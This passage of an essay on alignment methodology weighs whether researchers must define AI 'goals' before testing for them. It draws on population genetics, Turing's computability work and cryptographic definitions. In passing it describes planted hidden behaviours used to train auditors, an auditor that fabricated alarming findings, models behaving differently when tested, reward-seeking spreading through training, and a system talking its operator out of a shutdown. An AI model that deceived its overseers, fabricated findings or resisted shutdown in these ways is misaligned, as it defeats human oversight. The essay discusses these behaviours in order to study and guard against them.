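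Direct access also lets researchers find regularities that nobody would have looked for in behaviour. Training changes a model's weights, which are stored in large tables called matrices. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from a very simple part of this change, its rank-1 part. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the full change consists of 16 million numbers, but the rank-1 part is the product of one column and one row, so 8,000 numbers determine it. This part also grew along a nearly straight line during training. The researchers checked the pattern on 13 models and 10 training algorithms. By extrapolating from early in training, they obtained more than 96% of the final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster. They needed tests of reasoning to do this, but they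 did not need to define it.

Developers can also plant a behavior in a model to see whether a test finds it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models secret instructions to behave in particular ways and trained another model to uncover them. In their first attempts, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no hidden behavior. The resulting auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it seldom raised false alarms. Microbiologists similarly add known bacteria to a sample to check that a test detects them. In both fields, the check is useful only to the extent that what researchers plant resembles what they fear, and a goal that arises in training could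 be much harder to find than an instruction in a prompt.

Researchers can also copy some organisms and rerun their evolution. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his successors have grown twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor, freezing samples every 500 generations. After about 31,500 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The researchers thawed earlier samples and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later regained the ability, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it possible. The experiment took decades, whereas AI researchers can repeat a small training run in hours. But the largest runs are too expensive to repeat often, and outsiders usually can't inspect the most capable models. Zhong, for example, used a model with only 2 billion parameters.

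Exact copying also reproduces faults, so if a developer wrongly approves a model and customers run a million copies, every copy has the same fault. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, the Lumper, which they grew from pieces of earlier potatoes. The plants were nearly identical genetically, so a disease that could kill one could kill almost all of them.

### Selection without knowing what genes are

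Population genetics is the best precedent for what researchers can do with this access before they agree on definitions. By the early 1930s Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had worked out much of the mathematics of natural selection, although nobody showed that genes are made of DNA until 1944. The dark form of the peppered moth was rare around Manchester in 1848 and had almost replaced the pale form by about 1900. In 1924 Haldane calculated from this change that dark moths must have left about 50% more offspring than pale ones. Biologists did not identify the mutation that makes the moths dark until 2016.

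Some alignment researchers hope to measure selection pressures in training, as Haldane did for the peppered moth. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, so that people can measure and test claims about misaligned traits that they now mostly argue about in words. The team verified the framework in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

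Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation itself for this kind of training. Their population consists of pairs of prompts and answers. In place of an organism's offspring they use ω, the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. If s is the amount of some trait in an answer and T is the average of s, then

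ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term is the effect of selection. The second term measures changes in an answer's own trait score. It is zero for any trait one can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose that a model follows a user's hint in half of its answers, and that an update multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. If 75% of the answers that follow the hint are right, compared with 25% of the others, the average ω for hint-following answers is

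0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1.

The share of answers that follow the hint therefore rises from 50% to 55%, even though the grader rewards only correctness. If the hints were usually wrong and the two percentages were reversed, the share would fall to 45%. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested it by training a small model on arithmetic questions with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They then measured how much wrong hints swayed its answers to 512 other questions, and the change closely matched their estimates from the equation.

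This achievement is more limited than Haldane's would suggest. Researchers need the updated model to calculate ω, so the equation accounts for a change only after it has happened. Like fitness, ω also doesn't explain why some answers do better than others. AI researchers are better placed to find out why, because they can calculate ω for any answer they sample, while Haldane had to infer the moths' advantage from old records.

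The equation works for any trait that somebody can score, so an operational definition is enough. It is harder to apply to a goal inside the model, because an update can change how the model represents the goal, and the old measurement may then miss it. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of internal traits by training only the layers above the one they measured, but a developer training a whole model can't do that.

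Theories of selection also don't show how to classify the traits that spread. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough. If a developer spreads 10,000 training tasks over 100 environments, training can reinforce a trick about 100 times if it works in only one environment, and 10,000 times if it works in all of them. But as one reader pointed out, arithmetic probably also works in many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. The theory could explain why general strategies spread, but developers would still have to find out whether what spread is a harmless skill or a dangerous goal.

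Haldane also knew from Mendel's work that genes are discrete units that pass to offspring in predictable proportions, even though he did not know what they were made of. Nobody has found comparable units in the behaviour of AI models. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that good science often requires good concepts and that alignment researchers may need better ones. He suggests describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations within an AI that influence its actions. Training can strengthen or weaken a pattern. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it.

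Betley is probably right that alignment needs better concepts, but a concept can be useful before it is fully defined. Mendel gave a rule for how his units pass from parent to offspring, and geneticists made great use of it before they knew what the units were or agreed on their boundaries. An equally reliable rule for how training strengthens cognitive patterns might be more useful than a definition of a goal that covers every case.

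### Which way the difference points

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour means sound standards for producing and testing knowledge, so that researchers can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigour means building systems that reliably meet stated standards. In aeronautics, operational rigour rests on well-understood theory, while doctors often achieve it with only a partial understanding of how a treatment works. Nguyen argues that in AI it substitutes for understanding, because developers test and improve systems whose failures no theory predicts.

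Such tests can mislead. Image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, and a benchmark of ordinary farm photographs would not reveal this. Researchers can use scaling laws to predict how a larger model's average error will fall, but they have no general way to tell when an input differs so much from the training data that the model becomes unreliable. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know this. The gap is mainly one of epistemic rigour, and a perfect definition of a goal would not fill it.

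Conceptual rigour still matters, because researchers can't design a good test without deciding what it should measure. But they can revise that decision as they learn, and revision is easier when experiments are inexpensive and repeatable. The fact that AI systems are built therefore strengthens the argument from biology. Geneticists made progress by breeding flies and counting them. AI researchers can copy their subjects exactly and record every step of their development, so they should depend less than geneticists did on definitions agreed in advance.

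How much it helps that AI systems are built depends on whether developers make use of it. If a researcher suspects that one round of training made her model deceptive, she can return to the version saved before that round, repeat the round with a different grader, and compare the two resulting models on tests that neither grader used. That may take weeks and a lot of computing power, and a competitor may release a model in the meantime.

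## If biology is a poor guide, must goals be defined first?

A difference between biology and alignment can defeat the argument from biology without showing that researchers must define goals first. That stronger claim needs its own evidence. People who make it often cite computing and cryptography, where a precise definition came early and later researchers built on it. But these are analogies too, and they could fail for the same reasons as the analogy with biology.

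### Turing's definition of computation

People calculated for thousands of years without defining what a calculation procedure is. Euclid described a way to find the largest number that divides two others, and anyone could follow it and check the answer. A definition became necessary when the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a general procedure to determine whether any given formula of logic is provable. Someone who had found one could have presented it without a definition. But to prove that no such procedure exists, you have to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires saying what counts as one.

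Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined a computable number as one whose digits a certain kind of simple machine can write down. The machine has a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares, and it reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol in that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square after each digit. It has four states:

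1. Print 0, move right and go to state 2.
2. Move right and go to state 3.
3. Print 1, move right and go to state 4.
4. Move right and go to state 1.

With this definition Turing could prove things about all machines at once. He described a universal machine, which imitates any other machine if it has that machine's instructions on its tape. He also proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. If such a tester existed, someone could build a machine H that goes through all machines in order and runs the tester on each. H would print the first digit of the first machine that prints for ever, the second digit of the second such machine, and so on. H would never get stuck, so it would print for ever too, and would therefore be one of the machines that pass the test. But if H is the 50th machine to pass, then to find its own 50th digit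 it must first find its own 50th digit, so it gets stuck. This contradiction shows that the tester can't exist. Turing used this result to show that the procedure Hilbert wanted can't exist either.

Turing could not prove that his definition of computability was the right one, and he admitted that arguments for it had to be "appeals to intuition". He imagined a person calculating on squared paper, who can take in only a few symbols at a glance. He also showed that π, e and many other familiar numbers are computable, and outlined a proof that his definition agrees with one that the logician Alonzo Church had just published. That agreement is impressive because the two definitions look nothing alike. The main accounts of a goal have not converged in this way, and they disagree even about whether a bottle cap has one.

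Turing's work suggests when alignment would need a definition of a goal. A researcher can show that a model broke a promise without defining a goal, just as Euclid could find a common divisor without defining a procedure. But to prove that no model trained in a certain way has an unintended goal, she has to rule out every kind of goal, so she has to say what counts as one.

Even then, the definition might not give her a test. "Prints digits for ever" is precise, but no general test for it exists. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So if researchers defined goals by what a program computes, no method could tell for every possible program whether it has a goal. In principle, this limit doesn't apply to a model that always stops after a fixed number of words, because someone could try every input. In practice there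 are too many inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word prompts. More practically, Turing noted that one can often settle the question for particular classes of machine.

Nobody needed the definition to build a computer. Konrad Zuse finished a programmable one in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's paper.

### Semantic security

Cryptographers also had working systems before they had a good definition. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Other researchers soon built such systems, aiming to make it infeasible to recover a message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext, without the secret key.

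Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, explained why this aim was too weak. A method might be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences. It might also prevent someone from recovering the whole message but still reveal part of it. In poker played by telephone, for example, a player can cheat after learning only the colour of a hidden card.

One of their examples of a partial leak uses a prime number p and a suitable number g. To disguise a number x, you calculate gˣ and keep the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 11, g = 2 and x = 7, this gives 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 7. If p has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to recover x on an ordinary computer. But anyone can raise the disguised number to the power (p − 1)/2 and divide by p again. The remainder is 1 if x is even and p − 1 if x is odd. In this example, the disguised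 number is also 7, and 7⁵ = 16,807 leaves a remainder of 10, so x is odd.

Goldwasser and Micali proposed a stronger standard, now known as semantic security. It requires that anything someone can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext can also be computed efficiently without the ciphertext. Suppose a clinic sends out encrypted test results, 90% of which are negative. An eavesdropper who always guesses "negative" is right 90% of the time. If the encryption is semantically secure, seeing the ciphertext won't help her do noticeably better. The standard covers every property of the message, including odd ones such as whether it contains twice as many 1s as 0s.

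A system that always encrypts "negative" in the same way fails this test, because the eavesdropper can encrypt the word herself with the published key and compare the results. Goldwasser and Micali's system therefore used random coin tosses, which gave each message many possible ciphertexts. They proved that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem in number theory that was believed to be hard. That assumption could turn out to be wrong, and a large quantum computer could solve the problem. But the definition would still apply if the system were broken, and cryptographers already use it to judge replacements.

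A good definition can also replace a long list of requirements. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* describes a paper on electronic elections that listed at least seven requirements, some of them redundant, and the list was still incomplete. The modern approach is to describe an ideal election, in which people vote by secret ballot and learn only the total, and then require that the real system reveal nothing more.

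This precedent is weaker support for defining goals than it seems, because Goldwasser and Micali defined what an eavesdropper may gain from a ciphertext without defining meaning or what makes a fact worth hiding. The closest equivalent in alignment may be evaluation invariance. Like their definition, it compares two situations, one in which a model believes it is being tested and one in which it doesn't, and it doesn't require saying what a goal is.

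### What the definitions left out

A design can meet a definition of security and still leak secrets once it is built. A chip may take slightly longer over some steps than others, so an attacker who times it can learn something about the secret key. Other attackers measure its power use, or send it badly formatted messages and study the errors. These side-channel attacks use information that the definition left out.

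Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, explain that a defence against one kind of attack on a chip can make another easier. To hide differences in timing, engineers may add dummy steps so that the chip does the same amount of work for a 0 in the key as for a 1. But an attacker can then disturb the chip during a single step. If the final result is still correct, that step was a dummy, and the attacker learns that the key bit is 0.

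They also describe a failure in Bluetooth, which connects devices such as phones and headsets by short-range radio. Two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other points on a curve. Both then display a six-digit number, and their owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by intercepting the points and changing the y-coordinates of both points to zero. The displayed number depended only on the x-coordinates, so it still matched, and in a quarter of cases both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object. In his version the number depended on the whole point, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed the change.

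Even a correct proof about the right system can guarantee very little. Suppose it shows that anyone who can break a system in T steps can solve a hard problem in 2⁴⁰ × T steps. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about 18 minutes.

Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron and prefer the word "argument" to "proof". Their earlier paper, *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), was so controversial that the journal printed an *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledging that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for publication there. Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong". The two sides disagree less about definitions than this suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make researchers more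 precise and rule out some kinds of attack, which lets testers concentrate on others. Their examples are a reason to keep using definitions but check whether they fit the real system.

Wentworth concedes that the one-time pad, like the market for nails, worked without a formal theory. People could see that this method of encryption was secure long before anyone proved it. The sender adds a random key, as long as the message, and the receiver subtracts it. If the letters are numbers from 0 to 25, each letter M of the message becomes

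C = M + K (mod 26),

where K is the matching letter of the key. Every message of the same length is then consistent with the ciphertext. A California banker, Frank Miller, described the method in 1882, and Claude Shannon proved it secure in the 1940s.

Wentworth replies that without a proof it is hard to tell which parts of a method are essential. In a one-time pad, one essential part is never using a key twice. If two messages share a key, subtracting one ciphertext from the other gives

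C₁ − C₂ = M₁ − M₂ (mod 26),

so the key disappears and codebreakers can work on the messages directly. During the Second World War, Soviet printers duplicated some pads, and American codebreakers later read parts of nearly 3,000 messages. The case shows how a small change can ruin a secure method. It is weaker evidence that people need a formal definition, because Soviet cryptographers almost certainly knew the rule. They were probably just short of pads.

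### Does "goal" have a definition of this kind?

Computation and secrecy may be unusual in having powerful definitions, because people remember the concepts that turned out to have them and forget most of the others. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong asked what the true name of a crab would be. Several groups of crustaceans evolved a crab's shape separately. King crabs probably descend from hermit crabs, and horseshoe crabs are more closely related to spiders. A biologist can define one branch of the family tree exactly, but no simple formula covers everything that people call a crab. Ngo made a similar point when he compared intelligence to fitness rather than momentum.

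The usual answer is that concepts look messy until somebody finds the right theory. Newton's early notes on light, for example, were largely a list of things he had noticed, and people could see only later which of them mattered. Similarly, "crab" may be the wrong concept to formalise, and something more general about how animals pursue goals could be the right one. This is possible, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular concept can be formalised successfully.

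The same commenter raised a second difficulty, which I think matters more for alignment. Even if a clean definition of a goal exists, it may be hard to connect to what people care about. The laws of physics determine how a protein folds, but biologists could not predict most proteins' shapes from those laws. They needed AlphaFold, an AI system that learned from shapes biologists had already measured. Similarly, alignment researchers with a perfect theory of goals might still have to find the goal among a model's billions of numbers and then judge whether it was dangerous.

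A proposed definition can also be empty. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a colleague whose formula was meant to express that his operating system leaked nothing. Lipton proved that the formula was true of every function, so it could not distinguish a secure system from a leaky one. The utility-function account of a goal has the same defect unless it limits which utility functions count. Wentworth therefore wants both proofs and experiments to show that whatever satisfies a definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

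AI may speed up the search. In March 2026 *AI for agent foundations etc* described AI models as almost always useless for novel work in this field, but the models have become much better at mathematics since. Faster proofs will help most once someone has a definition that is worth proving things about.

### Altair's comparison with early computing

Altair thinks research on agents today resembles research on computation before electronic computers. Computation is the same whether a person, a chip or a set of gears carries it out, so mathematicians could work out much of its theory without experiments. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done this, because Archimedes had no experience of anything like a computing machine. But Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done it in the nineteenth century if they had needed to. He thinks people now have enough experience of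 agents and mainly need to understand what they already know. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to state and prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

Altair also suggested that Turing developed his theory in order to build better computers. A reader objected that Turing was solving Hilbert's problem in pure mathematics, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. Turing's 1936 paper supports the reader's account, since the "computer" in it is a person with a pencil. This weakens the comparison with agent foundations, because Turing had an exact problem and could tell when he had solved it, while nobody has given agent foundations a problem as exact as Hilbert's.

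Critics complained mostly about the lack of tests. One pointed out that humans and current AI models are both at least somewhat agent-like, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about a future system. Another compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear at energies far higher than they can reach. Altair answered that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality. He said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but after more than three years he doesn't yet have one to test.

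He took encouragement from nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions and explosions mostly right at the first attempt. But Enrico Fermi's team built more than a dozen smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction in 1942. And in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers, despite having excellent definitions and a well-tested theory, had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

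Experiments have limits too. *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* describes a man selling a fraudulent investment who points out that everyone so far has got back 144% of their money, and says that anyone who relies on observation rather than theory should expect this to continue. But his prediction also depends on a theory that nothing important will change. A developer who expects a stronger model to behave well because weaker ones did makes the same kind of assumption.

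In June 2026 another LessWrong contributor rejected the compromise that agent foundations only needs more empirical grounding. The contributor argued that if agency is like computation, researchers can develop a self-contained theory of it, and that if it isn't, experimenters should study something better defined. The contributor's analogy was that building computers did not improve the theory of computability. A reader replied that a theory might be valid without describing present AI systems, but would have to describe them to help with alignment.

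*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an essay from the same exchange, makes the choice less stark. It distinguishes four levels at which people define computation: what a Turing machine can do at all, how many steps different problems take, what is practical in our universe, and what a physical chip does. This raises the question of which level a definition of agency would belong to. One test is whether a proposed alignment method would still work in a universe with the same mathematics but different physics.

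This helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. Experiments with chips are irrelevant at the first level but indispensable at the last, as side-channel attacks show. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs an answer at the last level, even if the best theory of agency turns out to belong at the first.

### Options between defining goals first and never defining them

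Researchers could define narrower properties instead of goals, as Goldwasser and Micali did with secrecy. For example, they could require that a system stop within a second whenever its operator presses a button. Engineers can state and test this requirement without a theory of agency. But a system could meet it and still talk the operator out of pressing the button. To rule that out, researchers would have to define manipulation. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this is very hard, because people's goals are partly unsettled and other people can change them. Good advice and brainwashing both change what someone wants, and nobody has found a principled way to separate them. Narrow properties therefore work best when they don't depend on what people want.

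Another option is to define goals only for a restricted class of systems. Suppose a delivery company's route planner lists the possible routes, predicts how long each will take and chooses the shortest. Its goal is the quantity it minimises, which anyone can read in the code. A language model that plans the same route has no such line of code. The company could let the language model propose routes and leave the choice to the planner, but the model could still influence the outcome by proposing only routes that pass a certain shop. The definition is exact for the planner but doesn't cover the combined system. A restricted definition may still be useful, just as chemists can make many simple materials to order even though they can't work out the properties of every possible molecule.

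Definitions and experiments can also correct each other, which is how cryptography has mostly progressed. Semantic security originally concerned only eavesdroppers. In the early 1990s cryptographers defined a stronger standard for attackers who can also send altered ciphertexts and see how the receiver responds. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could, in practice, decrypt a message by sending a web server up to about a million altered versions and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted. The stronger standard then became a normal requirement for new systems.

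Alignment researchers could work the same way by proposing a definition of one kind of goal, training models to have that goal in unusual forms, and revising the definition when it misses some of them. This differs from Cleland's advice to wait for a theory before defining life, because the early definitions are meant to fail in ways researchers can learn from. The method is weaker in alignment than in cryptography, because cryptographers who break a system usually publish the attack, while researchers can't count on a model that evades a definition to reveal it. Correction can also be slow. Nine years passed between the Bluetooth proof and the attack. Researchers should therefore rely on this method mainly while models are weak enough that mistakes can be corrected.

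The researcher deciding whether to approve a release can use a restricted definition only if her model belongs to the class it covers. She can use a narrow definition right away, such as one based on whether the model breaks its promises more often when doing so is advantageous. Colleagues can help her improve this test by trying to train models that break promises but still pass it.
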